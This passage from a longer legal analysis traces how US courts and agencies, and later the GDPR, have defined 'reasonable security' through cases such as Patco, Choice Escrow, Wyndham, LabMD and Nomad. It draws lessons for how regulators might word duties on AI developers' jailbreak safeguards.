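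The ruling did not end the case. The court left open whether a customer has duties of its own when the bank's security is unreasonable. It also left open whether a keylogger had caused the theft, because an anti-virus scan after the fraud had deleted the evidence. It dismissed Patco's negligence claim because Article 4A already sets the standard of care for both sides, and it suggested that settling might be wiser. In November 2012 the bank agreed to repay the $345,000 with about $45,000 in interest, as Zetter (2012) reported in *Bank Agrees to Reimburse Hacking Victim $300K in Precedent-Setting Case*.

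### Choice Escrow: a safeguard the customer refused

The Eighth Circuit ruled for the bank in *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014). Choice, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until their property purchases closed. BancorpSouth required passwords and used software that recognised each employee's computer. It also offered customers dual control, which required a second employee to log in and approve every payment, and a daily limit on transfers. Choice declined both and signed a waiver acknowledging the risk of going without dual control.

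In November 2009 Choice heard about a scam in which criminals used a virus to steal passwords and then wired money abroad. It asked BancorpSouth whether the bank could limit foreign transfers. A bank employee replied that the bank could not block only foreign transfers, and again recommended dual control because a hacker would then need more than one user's details. Choice declined a second time because one of its employees was often alone in the office. In March 2010, after a virus infected a Choice employee's computer, a thief used her password, imitated her computer and wired $440,000 to Cyprus.

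Choice argued that a reasonable procedure had to include a person checking each payment for anything odd. The court disagreed. Article 4A does not mention such reviews, and a senior vice president testified that the bank made tens of thousands of transfers for about 400,000 customers and that checking each one was impractical. Choice offered no evidence against this, and its own expert conceded that dual control could be a commercially reasonable procedure.

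The judges then turned to the regulators' 2005 guidance, which both sides accepted as the standard. The bank met it by combining a password with a check that it recognised the customer's computer. But by 2009 criminals had software that could imitate a victim's computer, and the court acknowledged that the measures recommended in 2005 might no longer have been enough. BancorpSouth had responded by offering dual control. Two employees of one company were unlikely to fall for the same scam, and a payment awaiting approval would have alerted the staff. The court therefore gave the bank credit for following the guidance and for going beyond it when the threat changed.

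The court still had to decide whether dual control suited this customer. Choice had two authorised users, both full-time, so one could enter a payment in the morning and the other could approve it in the afternoon. It knew its closing dates in advance and seldom needed to send money at short notice. Under Article 4A, an informed customer that refuses a suitable safeguard because a riskier one is cheaper or more convenient bears the loss if the riskier one fails. Choice bore the whole $440,000 loss, and the court also allowed the bank to seek legal fees from it.

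Differences in the evidence explain why the two rulings seem to conflict on whether banks need to review payments by hand. Patco's payments were so regular that the fraudulent ones stood out, the bank already had scores showing which few payments to look at, and similar banks were checking theirs. Choice's transfers ranged from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand dollars with no particular pattern, and the stolen sum was not the largest it had sent. A reviewer would have had little to notice except a memo reading "invoice:equipment", which was odd for a company that handled property sales.

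These cases are of limited use in building a test for models, because Article 4A divides a loss between two businesses that have a contract. A business that buys access to a model and switches off an optional filter might be treated like Choice. The hypothetical victims of a computer worm described by Van der Merwe and colleagues could not be treated that way, because nobody offered them a safeguard to refuse.

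### Wyndham: three intrusions and no rulebook

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel stored its guests' names, addresses and card details on its own computer system, which Wyndham managed and connected to its corporate network. The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015) describes three intrusions alleged by the FTC. In one, in April 2008, hackers broke into the local network of a hotel in Phoenix. They guessed user names and passwords to get into an administrator's account on Wyndham's network, and sent information from more than 500,000 accounts to an internet domain in Russia.

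In March 2009 hackers again got in through an administrator's account and took the card details of about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham did not notice for two months, until customers complained about fraudulent charges. It then found that more than thirty hotels' computers had the same malicious software that hackers had used in the first attack. Late that year hackers got in a third time and took about 69,000 customers' details from 28 hotels. Wyndham learned of this from a card company in January 2010. The FTC put the total fraud at $10.6 million or more, about $17 for each of the 619,000 people affected.

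The FTC sued Wyndham in federal court in June 2012, alleging deception and unfairness. Wyndham asked the judge to dismiss the case, and she refused. The appeals court then agreed to hear an immediate appeal on whether the FTC could treat poor security as an unfair practice and, if so, whether Wyndham had fair warning that its own security might count as one.

In August 2015 the three judges answered yes to both. Wyndham had argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime. Judge Thomas Ambro replied that a company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen, even if a criminal directly causes it, and that Wyndham could hardly call the second and third attacks unforeseeable. Wyndham also warned that the FTC could then sue supermarkets over banana peels on the floor. The court answered that a supermarket should hardly escape liability if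 it left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell.

### Fair notice

The second question comes from the US Constitution, whose guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing people under a law so unclear that they could not tell what it forbade. Wyndham said that it could not have known what to do because the FTC had never issued rules on data security. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business interests, made the same complaint on behalf of companies generally in a brief supporting Wyndham (*FTC v. Wyndham Hotels & Resorts, LLC*, 2014).

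How much warning a company can demand depends on who interprets the law. Several courts have held that when judges defer to an agency's reading, the company must be able to learn that reading with "ascertainable certainty". Companies need this protection because an agency may choose any reasonable reading and may change it after an election. When judges interpret a statute themselves, a company need only be able to foresee that a court might apply it to what the company did. A law on business conduct then gives too little warning only if it is so vague that it sets no standard at all.

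Wyndham wanted the stricter test, but the judges counted seven times it had argued that the FTC had issued no rule or decision on security that deserved deference. They accepted that position and held that it meant they were interpreting the statute themselves, so the less strict test applied. The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, so a company fighting an unfairness charge today would probably face the less strict test as well.

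Wyndham could not meet it. The court called the unfairness test a cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the probability and expected size of the harm at a given level of security against the costs to consumers of investing in stronger security. Hand's formula counts the cost to the owner instead. The judges admitted that the standard is "far from precise" and that some cases will be borderline, but they held that due process does not entitle a company to "such precision as would eliminate all close calls".

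As the FTC described it, Wyndham's security fell clearly short of the standard. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall, not even a weak one, at critical points in its network, had not encrypted some customer files, and let some users keep factory-set passwords. One hotel's system used its manufacturer's name as both user name and password. The court also thought that after the second attack, at the latest, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court might find such security inadequate.

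The FTC had also given some warning. Its 2007 guidebook for businesses advised using firewalls and strong passwords, considering encryption, and planning for breaches. The FTC had published complaints against other companies before the first attack. The court compared one of these, a 2006 complaint against the payment processor CardSystems Solutions, with the complaint against Wyndham and found a close match for every allegation.

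This partly supports Solove and Hartzog's claim that FTC settlements work like common law. The judges accepted the complaints as useful notice because the commissioners have to vote on them and the complaints show what conduct the agency thinks fails the test. They agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were "of little use", since a company admits nothing in them and they mostly set duties for the future. In a footnote, the judges doubted whether it was fair to expect businesses in 2008 to have read FTC complaints. When asked how a company would have known to look, the FTC's lawyer said only that a careful general counsel follows what the agency does.

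The court never decided whether Wyndham's security was unfair. At that stage it had to take the FTC's allegations as true, and the parties settled before trial.

### The card industry's standard as a yardstick

Wyndham's hotel company settled with the FTC in December 2015, admitting no violation. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Stipulated Order for Injunction* (2015) required it to run a security programme for card data for twenty years. The programme had to be "reasonably designed", and its required elements closely followed the list the FTC had used since its Microsoft case. The order also gave the company a way to prove that it had complied.

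Every year an independent assessor had to check the company against the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a detailed set of requirements that the card industry wrote for businesses that take cards. If the assessor certified full compliance, along with some additional points, the company counted as having a reasonable programme until the next annual assessment was due. Without full certification, it had sixty days to get certified on the requirements it had missed. The order also allowed for any standard that replaced PCI DSS.

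The FTC added its own conditions to the card industry's. The assessor also had to certify that it was independent, that Wyndham followed a formal process for assessing risks, and that Wyndham treated the hotels' networks as untrusted, since the hackers had got in through them. A certificate gave Wyndham no protection for a practice that it had misled the assessor about, or had since changed significantly without a new certification. After any breach involving more than 10,000 card numbers, Wyndham had to commission a forensic report and give it to the FTC.

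The order covered only card data and protected only Wyndham, so another hotel chain with a perfect PCI DSS certificate could not have relied on it. Wyndham's general counsel, Scott McLester, overstated its reach when he welcomed it, telling Fortune (2015) that "the FTC has now published its expectations for what companies must do". The order did show how an agency can keep a general standard of reasonableness and still tell a company in advance what will satisfy it. This approach depends on having an outside standard detailed enough to check item by item, and assessors qualified to check it.

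### LabMD: a billing computer and a music program

LabMD was a laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In about 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. People used LimeWire mostly to swap music and videos. It let them search the folders that others on the network had chosen to share, and two to five million people were logged in at any time. The manager had shared her documents folder, which between July 2007 and May 2008 contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people.

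A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file in February 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its help. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), Tiversa falsely told LabMD that others were searching for the file and downloading it. LabMD refused the offer and removed LimeWire, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

The FTC issued its complaint in August 2013, listing seven general failings that included poor staff training, outdated software and no adequate means of detecting unauthorised programs. The agency's administrative law judge dismissed the case after a hearing because the FTC had not proved that the lapses had caused, or were likely to cause, substantial injury. In July 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision. They held that disclosing medical information was itself an injury and that exposing the file on such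 a network was likely to cause more. They ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme and have it assessed every two years for twenty years.

In June 2018 the appeals court struck down the order. Judge Gerald Tjoflat wrote that to find a practice unfair, the FTC must show substantial injury and also base its standard on the Constitution, a statute or the common law. The commissioners had not named a source, but he thought it was plainly the common law of negligence. The court then assumed for the sake of argument that the FTC was right and that LabMD's careless security was an unfair practice. Wiley Rein told clients in *FTC Rebuked in LabMD Case* (2018) that the court had not addressed the key substantive questions, including what type of consumer injury counts.

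An agency that wants to call weak model safeguards unfair could meet Tjoflat's requirement fairly easily, because negligence law covers careless developers too. The requirement would matter more for a new kind of harm that no existing law recognises.

### The order that named no act

The court objected to the remedy. At the time, a company that violated a final FTC order could owe up to $41,484 per violation, or per day if the violation continued. Courts had long held that an order that carries such penalties must tell the company clearly what it may not do. The order against LabMD did not forbid anything. Tjoflat wrote that it told the company to replace its whole programme with one that met "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

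He illustrated the problem with an imaginary hearing. Suppose the FTC asks a judge to hold LabMD in contempt because its programme lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. The order does not mention x, so it gives the judge no basis for choosing between them, and the FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, as it must. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, he would be changing the order in the middle of the hearing. The FTC could return later for y, then z, until the judge was in effect running LabMD's business on the FTC's behalf.

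The court indicated that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. A judge could have checked whether the company had done so.

Tjoflat's example is persuasive for close disputes, but not every dispute would be close. A company under the same order that used no passwords at all would struggle to find a credible expert to defend it, and a judge could rule against it without inventing a requirement. The Third Circuit had asked whether Wyndham could foresee liability on the extreme facts the FTC alleged, while the Eleventh Circuit tested the LabMD order against a disagreement between two good experts. The courts reached different conclusions partly because they used such different examples, and partly because one was ruling on a lawsuit and the other on an order.

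Specific orders can also become outdated. DFRLab dates the FTC's last charge over failing to make staff change their passwords periodically to 2011, but the 2013 complaint against LabMD included one. An order in July 2016 that required periodic changes would have bound LabMD for twenty years to a practice that the FTC itself had come to doubt. A vague order avoids this problem because what counts as reasonable can change while the order is in force.

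Lawyers disagreed about how much the FTC had lost. Royall, Cunningham and Rawicki (2018), in *The Eleventh Circuit Limits the FTC's Authority to Challenge Practices as "Unfair"*, wrote that the decision significantly limited the agency's freedom to bring and settle unfairness cases. Alston & Bird's *LabMD* (2018) warned clients not to assume that the FTC could no longer regulate cybersecurity. The opinion supports Alston & Bird on the agency's authority, since the court assumed that LabMD had broken the law. Royall, Cunningham and Rawicki have the stronger argument on settlements, because the FTC had used the same general wording in its orders since 2002, and a company negotiating with the agency could now argue that no judge would enforce it. The agency soon began writing more specific orders.

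### When a vague standard survives

A judge deciding a claim for damages or a refund looks back at one event. In the Patco case, the court had the risk scores, the date on which the bank changed its threshold, and testimony about what other banks were doing that month. That was enough detail for the judges to decide whether the bank's security was "commercially reasonable". An order covers future events, so the company has to decide what to do before anyone has collected the evidence. A company that misjudges what an order requires can owe penalties for every day of the mistake, even if nobody is hurt, whereas one that misjudged a past duty normally pays for the harm it caused.

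The wording of a model developer's duty should therefore depend on how it will be enforced. A legislature could reasonably make developers liable for harm that "reasonable safeguards" would have prevented, and leave judges to work out the details case by case. An agency that ordered one developer to "maintain reasonable safeguards" would risk the same result as in the LabMD case. It would do better to order the developer to run a named test before each release, or to answer reports of jailbreaks within a fixed number of days, because a judge can tell whether the developer has complied.

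An outside benchmark can make a vague legal standard easier to apply, but the courts did not treat it as conclusive. The same federal guidance helped BancorpSouth but did not protect Ocean Bank, which had weakened a system that complied with it. BancorpSouth's case also suggests that a benchmark becomes outdated as attacks change, since the court considered how the bank had responded to threats that emerged after 2005.

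None of these courts had to rule on a company that took most of the sensible precautions and was still breached by a skilled attacker. Ocean Bank ignored its own alarms, Wyndham allegedly left out basic protections, and the Eleventh Circuit only assumed that LabMD had been careless. BancorpSouth came closest, but it won largely because its customer had twice refused the safeguard that would probably have stopped the theft. The vague standard worked in these cases partly because the facts were one-sided. Disputes over jailbreaks will often be closer, since every developer's safeguards fail some of the time, and judges will have to decide what rate of failure makes a safeguard inadequate.

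## 2016 to 2026: benchmarks written into rules, safe harbours and orders

While LabMD was still fighting the FTC, officials elsewhere tried to tell companies in advance what counted as reasonable security. California law already required businesses to protect residents' personal information with "reasonable security procedures and practices". In February 2016 the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, issued a list of measures that she said this phrase required.

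### California's floor

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, published the list as twenty "Critical Security Controls" in order of priority. The first is to list every device on the network, because a company cannot protect a laptop it doesn't know about, and the last is to test its defences with trial attacks. In the California Department of Justice's *California Data Breach Report* (2016), Harris's office called the controls a minimum for any organisation that holds personal information. It wrote that failing to implement all the controls that apply to an organisation's environment "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

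Harris's office described the twenty controls as a minimum, so a company that lacks an applicable one has fallen short, and a company that has them all could still lose a lawsuit. *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, called the statement both a bright-line rule and an effort to "regulate-by-report". The second description is more accurate, because the document opens with a notice that it is neither legal advice nor state policy. A judge may therefore treat the list as evidence of what careful companies do but does not have to follow it.

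The line is also less clear than it looks. A company can argue that a control does not apply to it, or that it has applied the control in a way that suits its size. The attorney general's office gave the example of a small business that counts its computers by hand while a larger one uses software. Two experts could easily disagree about whether a firm with 300 computers may still count by hand, though the list does require the firm to count them.

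Harris's office tied its statement to the October 2015 version of the controls and did not say what would happen when the Center revised them. The Center's 2021 version has eighteen controls. The office also complained that people did not change their passwords often enough, and that advice became outdated sooner, when the FTC's post against forced changes appeared a few weeks later.

### Ohio's safe harbour

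Ohio took the opposite approach in 2018 and offered companies protection for meeting a benchmark. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a company an affirmative defence when customers sue it after a data breach, provided it followed a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. An affirmative defence, if the defendant proves it, defeats a claim even if the claimant's allegations are true.

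The statute names the frameworks, which include the CIS controls, the international ISO 27000 standards and several publications by NIST, the US standards agency. A company in a regulated industry can rely on the federal security requirements for that industry. The card industry's standard, PCI DSS, counts only if the company also conforms to another listed framework, so Wyndham's card-data certificate alone would not have been enough. When the publisher of a framework revises it, the company has a year to conform to the new version, a mechanism that California's statement lacked.

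The defence covers only tort claims, such as negligence, alleging that a lack of reasonable security caused a breach. It does not cover contract claims or action by a federal regulator. The company must also have followed its written programme, and the programme's scale must suit the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of the data, and the cost of better tools. Several of these factors come directly from the FTC's orders.

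Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, another law firm's note, warned that the defence might be hard to establish, because frameworks such as NIST's have no standard certification process. A company may need expert witnesses to show that it conformed, and the claimant will hire others to dispute this. The test still includes the word "reasonably", but it now applies to a comparison between a company's programme and a published document, which gives the experts much less to argue about than reasonable security in general.

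Utah's 2021 law resembles Ohio's, but it denies the defence to a company that knew of a threat, failed to act within a reasonable time, and then suffered a breach from that threat. Ocean Bank might have lost the defence on that ground because it ignored its own risk scores. Connecticut's 2021 law protects conforming companies only from punitive damages, so their customers can still recover what they lost. Iowa adopted a defence like Ohio's in 2023.

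Texas followed in 2025 with a law that shields businesses with fewer than 250 employees from exemplary (punitive) damages if they meet security requirements that increase with their size. Firms with fewer than 20 employees need simple measures such as password rules and staff training, those with 20 to 99 need the basic set of CIS controls, and larger ones need a full framework. Tennessee's 2024 law sets no benchmark and protects companies from class actions over breaches unless they were at least grossly negligent, so a company gains no extra protection by improving its security from poor to good. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed a broad safe harbour in 2024, saying it could leave consumers' data less secure.

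### The Safeguards Rule

In 1999 Congress gave the FTC power to write security rules for financial businesses that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. The FTC's Safeguards Rule took effect in 2003 and required much the same programme as the Microsoft order. The FTC rewrote the rule in *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), which required companies to produce a written risk assessment that met set criteria and to adopt safeguards on listed subjects, including encryption, access, testing and the response to an attack.

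The current text, published in the eCFR (the online federal code) as *Elements*, is specific enough for an outsider to check whether a company complies. A company must encrypt all the customer information it holds or sends over outside networks, and require a second login step from anyone who logs in to its systems. It must dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, with some exceptions. Unless it monitors its systems continuously, it must run a trial attack every year and scan for known weaknesses every six months. The extra duties on written risk assessment and testing apply to companies with more than 5,000 consumers, according to LexBlog, a site that collects lawyers' posts.

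The FTC's handling of exceptions is the most useful part for anyone drafting a rule on model safeguards. Each company must appoint a "Qualified Individual" to run its programme. If encryption is infeasible, that person may approve an effective alternative. They may also approve, in writing, a substitute for the second login step if it is reasonably equivalent or more secure. A company can depart from the list without breaking the rule, but only with that person's approval. The weakness is that the company chooses and pays the person. The FTC can still challenge an approved alternative that did not work.

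The FTC proposed these changes in 2019 and did not require companies to comply with most of them until June 2023. The four-year delay was tolerable because encryption and login codes change slowly. A rule that named particular defences against jailbreaks would probably be out of date before it took effect.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a car dealer with 10,000 loan customers lets its staff log in with a password alone, and a thief uses a stolen password to copy the customers' files.

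A customer who sues in California has to prove that the dealer's security was unreasonable and that this led to the theft. She can cite Harris's list, which included a second login step for several kinds of account, but the dealer can answer that the list is not law. Since 2020 the state's consumer privacy statute has let people in her position claim a fixed sum without proving a financial loss, though they still have to prove that the security was unreasonable. That makes the list more useful to her.

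In Ohio she would bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the dealer could defeat it by proving that its written programme conformed to a named framework and that it followed the programme. If the framework calls for a second login step, the dealer has to explain how it conformed without one. If the defence fails, she still has to prove carelessness.

The customer has no claim of her own under the Safeguards Rule, because only regulators enforce it. The FTC can ask the dealer for its records even if no theft has occurred, and if there is neither a second login step nor a written approval of something equivalent, the dealer has violated the rule. Of the three systems, only this one would have let the dealer know before the theft whether its safeguards were adequate. But it doesn't compensate the customer, as a lawsuit might.

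### The FTC's orders after LabMD

After the Eleventh Circuit struck down its order against LabMD, the FTC announced that it would write more specific orders. DFRLab examined the fourteen orders that followed between 2019 and 2024.

| Safeguard that the FTC required | Orders (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Regular trial attacks (penetration testing) | 12 |
| Controls on access to data | 8 |
| Logging and monitoring of access to sensitive information | 7 |
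| Second login step | 6 |
| Review of program code | 3 |

Some orders named measures specific to the company's failings. D-Link had to provide automatic updates for its devices, InfoTrax had to detect unknown files on its systems, and Zoom had to limit repeated login attempts. Nine orders set a deadline of 30 to 180 days for the programme. Companies also had to document their risk assessments every twelve months and after any security incident.

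The new orders kept the general duty to find and control risks, though that duty had troubled the court. A judge could still enforce the specific items if the duty proved too vague. DFRLab thinks the mixture is sensible, since a purely general duty lets companies neglect measures they would rather avoid, such as deleting old data. Since 2005 the FTC had faulted companies for keeping data too long, but it first ordered a published deletion schedule in its cases against Chegg, Drizly and Blackbaud in 2023 and 2024.

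The orders also continued to go beyond the cases that produced them. Only three complaints in DFRLab's whole collection faulted a company for lacking a second login step, yet six orders required one. Twelve companies had to test their systems regularly by attacking them, but DFRLab reports no required level of resistance. A judge can check that the test took place, but whether a bad result breaks the order depends on the general duty to control known risks.

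### M.D. Anderson and "a mechanism"

A requirement that is easier to check can fail in a different way. In 2012 a thief stole a faculty member's laptop from M.D. Anderson, a cancer hospital run by the University of Texas. The laptop was unencrypted, had no password and held the records of 29,021 people. That same year a trainee lost an unencrypted USB drive with records on more than 2,000 people, and in 2013 a visiting researcher lost another with records on nearly 3,600.

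The hospital reported the losses to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the federal privacy law for health records. HHS fined it $4,348,000, partly for disclosing the records and partly for breaking a regulation that requires health organisations to "implement a mechanism to encrypt" electronic patient records, unless they can justify doing something else.

In *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit held that the hospital had complied. Its written policy required staff to encrypt portable devices, it gave them a tool and training to do so, and it had ways of encrypting emails and files. HHS answered that the three lost devices were not encrypted. Oldham agreed, but said this showed only that three people had ignored the mechanism or that the hospital had not enforced it strictly enough. The regulation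 does not specify how effective a mechanism must be, or how well it must withstand human error and hackers.

In his example, a company pays millions of dollars for military-grade encryption on a million USB drives, and someone in the factory forgets to encrypt three. On HHS's reading, the company has broken the rule. Oldham thought the agency could write a rule that strict but had not.

The court had three further reasons for overturning the fine. HHS had treated any loss of records as a disclosure, but its own regulation defined disclosure as passing information to someone outside the organisation, and HHS could not show that anyone outside had received the records. The agency had imposed no penalty on another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, after a burglar took an unencrypted laptop with records on more than 33,000 patients, and it gave no reason for the difference. HHS had also applied an annual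 limit of $1.5 million per type of violation, although Congress had set the limit at $100,000. It conceded during the case that it could not defend a fine of more than $450,000.

Oldham's reading of the encryption rule is hard to fault, but it lets a hospital comply while the records of about 34,000 people leave the building unprotected. The regulation was a process test that required only that a measure exist. A rule requiring model developers to have "a mechanism" to refuse requests for help with weapons would have the same gap, because a filter that stops one attempt in ten would satisfy it.

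The Safeguards Rule shows one way to fix this. It requires companies to encrypt "all customer information", so a single unencrypted laptop breaks the rule unless the company has approved an alternative. That wording would put M.D. Anderson in breach, but also Oldham's imaginary company, which was careful and had three unencrypted drives out of a million. A rule could instead set a rate, for example that a yearly count must find at least 99.9 per cent of portable devices encrypted. Oldham's company would pass easily, and a hospital that had only told its staff to encrypt would have to find out whether they did. Such a count is simple for encryption, because a device is either encrypted or not. Counting the attacks that a model's safeguards stop is much harder, because the result depends on who is attacking.

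### Do companies that meet a benchmark suffer fewer breaches?

In September 2013, an assessor certified that Target, the American retail chain, met PCI DSS. In late November, thieves began stealing card numbers from its shop registers, and they took about 40 million. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's staff, reconstructs the attack. The thieves apparently entered with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and then reached the part of the network that handled payments. Target's detection software raised alarms, but its staff did not act on them in time, and the company learned of the theft from the Justice Department.

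The Target case shows that a certificate describes a company only on the days of the assessment, and that an assessor who confirms that alarms exist may learn little about how staff will respond to them. One case cannot show that the standard is useless. The assessor may have missed a failing, or Target may have complied in September and slipped by November.

Verizon, whose investigators examine card thefts, claimed the opposite in its 2015 report on PCI compliance, saying that in ten years it had not found one breached company that fully complied at the time of the breach. This is weak evidence that the standard works, because Verizon would have found the same thing if the standard did little good. PCI DSS contains hundreds of requirements, and an investigator who already knows that thieves got in will almost always find one that the company missed.

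Harris's office had a similar difficulty in 2016. It reviewed 657 breaches that companies and public bodies had reported since 2012, affecting more than 49 million records. It judged that the basic measures in the CIS controls could have prevented many of them, or helped organisations detect and correct them faster. Its staff matched types of breach to the controls that address them, such as training for fraudulent emails and encryption for stolen laptops. They did not compare the breached organisations with others that had not been breached. If 80 of every 100 breached companies lacked a control, that would be evidence that the control prevents breaches only if fewer than 80 of every 100 unbreached companies lacked it.

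The office's figures on health care are relevant to the M.D. Anderson rule. A failure to encrypt accounted for 55 per cent of breaches in that sector and 16 per cent elsewhere, even though health care was the sector with a federal regulation on encrypting records. The difference may arise because hospitals take more laptops off site or report their losses more faithfully, but the regulation had not made encryption routine.

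Researchers have come closer to measuring the effect by following organisations over time. Kwon and Johnson, in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), found that health organisations that invested in security before a failure had fewer failures afterwards than those that invested in response to one. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment, perhaps because organisations that buy a product to satisfy a regulator use it less carefully. The study could not assign investment at random, and organisations that invest early probably differ in other ways too.

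The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Part of that difference must come from the kind of organisation that seeks a certificate, and nobody has established how much.

The evidence for some individual controls is better. Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft, in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (2023), studied business accounts on the company's own service and estimated that a second login step cut the risk of a takeover by about 99 per cent. The reduction was almost as large for accounts whose passwords had leaked. Microsoft sells the product, and the estimate covers only one type of attack, but the finding supports the FTC's argument that a second step would probably have stopped the intruder at Drizly. Regulators therefore have better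 grounds for requiring a few measures with tested effects than for treating a certificate of compliance with a long list of controls as proof of safety.

### Illuminate Education and Illusory Systems

In December 2025 the FTC proposed orders against two companies that had suffered attacks. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, noted that both orders would last ten years rather than the usual twenty.

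Illuminate Education sells software to schools. The FTC alleged that in December 2021 hackers used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier to reach the personal data of about 10 million students. The company stored students' information unencrypted until January 2022, although a contractor had warned it of numerous weaknesses as early as 2020. It was also slow to tell schools about the breach. Almost all of these failings appear in FTC complaints from the previous two decades.

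The proposed order required a second login step, regular reviews of who had access, and an inventory of the data. It also told Illuminate to delete information it did not need and to publish a schedule for deleting the rest. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked for stricter terms on keeping data, and its *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) reports that the FTC adopted many of its suggestions. The agency approved the modified order on 5 June 2026, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. Critics who describe FTC settlements as private bargains often overlook this outside influence.

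Illusory Systems, which traded as Nomad, ran a "bridge" that moved cryptocurrency between networks. Customers deposited assets, and automatic programs locked them and issued equivalents on the other network. On 21 June 2022 the company updated one of these programs in response to a security audit. The FTC's *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc* alleges that the update, combined with an older setting, made the program accept withdrawal messages without checking that they were genuine. On 1 August someone exploited the flaw, and others copied the method in hundreds of nearly identical transactions. Within hours they had taken about $186 million, almost everything in the bridge. The company recovered assets worth about $37.5 million, and users lost more than $100 million.

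According to the FTC, Nomad had mostly tested whether its programs accepted valid messages and had not tested whether they rejected certain invalid ones. An engineer had warned the chief executive months earlier that the rush to release code was preventing proper testing. The company had no automatic way to notice strange transactions and first heard of the theft from a social media user. Its lead engineers at first suspected that the user's screenshots were fakes. Nomad also had no switch to stop the bridge, although its marketing had mocked the "absurdity of letting $100M exit in one transaction without any circuit breakers". An engineer on a plane had to pass snippets of code to a colleague by chat, and the bridge was empty by the time they could shut it down.

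The complaint alleges unfairness, and also deception because Nomad had advertised itself as "security-first". The FTC applied the same test it has used since 2002. Christopher Mufarrige, head of its consumer protection bureau, said the law requires "reasonable security measures", according to CyberScoop's *FTC settles with Illusory Systems in 2022 cryptocurrency hack*. The agency again relied on foresight and cost, alleging that the company knew of the danger and that readily available, relatively low-cost measures could have prevented or limited the loss.

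Nomad is the data-security case closest to a jailbreak. The attackers sent the program input that it should have rejected, and they didn't need to steal a password. Once one of them found input that worked, others only had to copy it. A developer would repeat Nomad's mistake if it tested its model only with ordinary questions.

The remedy is more specific than the charge. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Illusory neither admits nor denies the allegations. The proposed order requires a quick way to pause or limit any system the company runs that can take irreversible actions, such as sending unrecoverable payments, when that system behaves unexpectedly. If this is technically infeasible, the responsible executive must explain why to the FTC in writing, under penalty of perjury. This resembles the written exceptions in the Safeguards Rule, except that the explanation goes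 to the agency and not only into the company's files. The FTC (2025) invited comments on the proposal until 20 January 2026.

The order is also stricter about audits than the one against Microsoft. An independent assessor must report after the first year and then every two years. The assessor may not rely mainly on what management says, and must describe the evidence examined, explain why it was sufficient, and state how many hours each team member worked.

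## 2018 to 2026: Europe asks for security appropriate to the risk

The FTC derived its security standard from a statute that does not mention security, but European legislators wrote a security duty into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied across the European Union since 25 May 2018, and the United Kingdom kept it in its own law after leaving. Under Article 32, organisations, both public and private, that handle personal data for themselves or for a client must provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk".

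### Article 32 factor by factor

The GDPR requires organisations to consider the state of the art when choosing security measures. It does not define the phrase, which means the best protection generally available at the time. Because protection keeps improving, Article 24 requires organisations to review their measures and update them where necessary.

The cost of a measure also counts, so an organisation need not buy every protection on the market. The nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing matter too. A dentist with 3,000 patients' medical records needs stronger protection than a choir with 3,000 email addresses, and a company with three million people's health records needs stronger protection still. Finally, the organisation has to consider how likely harm is to the people whose data it holds, and how severe that harm would be.

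Cost, likelihood and severity are the quantities in Hand's formula. The formula gives an answer once someone fills in the numbers, whereas Article 32 only requires organisations to take these factors into account. It doesn't specify whether a measure is required when it costs somewhat more than the loss it would prevent. Regulators and judges therefore have more discretion than they would under Hand's formula, and companies have less certainty.

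Article 32 also gives examples of measures to use where appropriate, including encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and a process for "regularly testing, assessing and evaluating the effectiveness" of the other measures. The FTC imposed a similar testing duty in 2002, but only on Microsoft. An organisation that follows an officially approved code of conduct or holds an approved certificate may cite this as one element in showing that it complied. This gives much weaker protection than Ohio's safe harbour, where conforming to a framework can defeat a claim outright.

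### The Bulgarian tax agency

The main judgment on Article 32 is *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU tells national courts how to interpret EU law and leaves them to decide the case. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a case note in a law journal, calls *VB* the court's first judgment specifically on those requirements.

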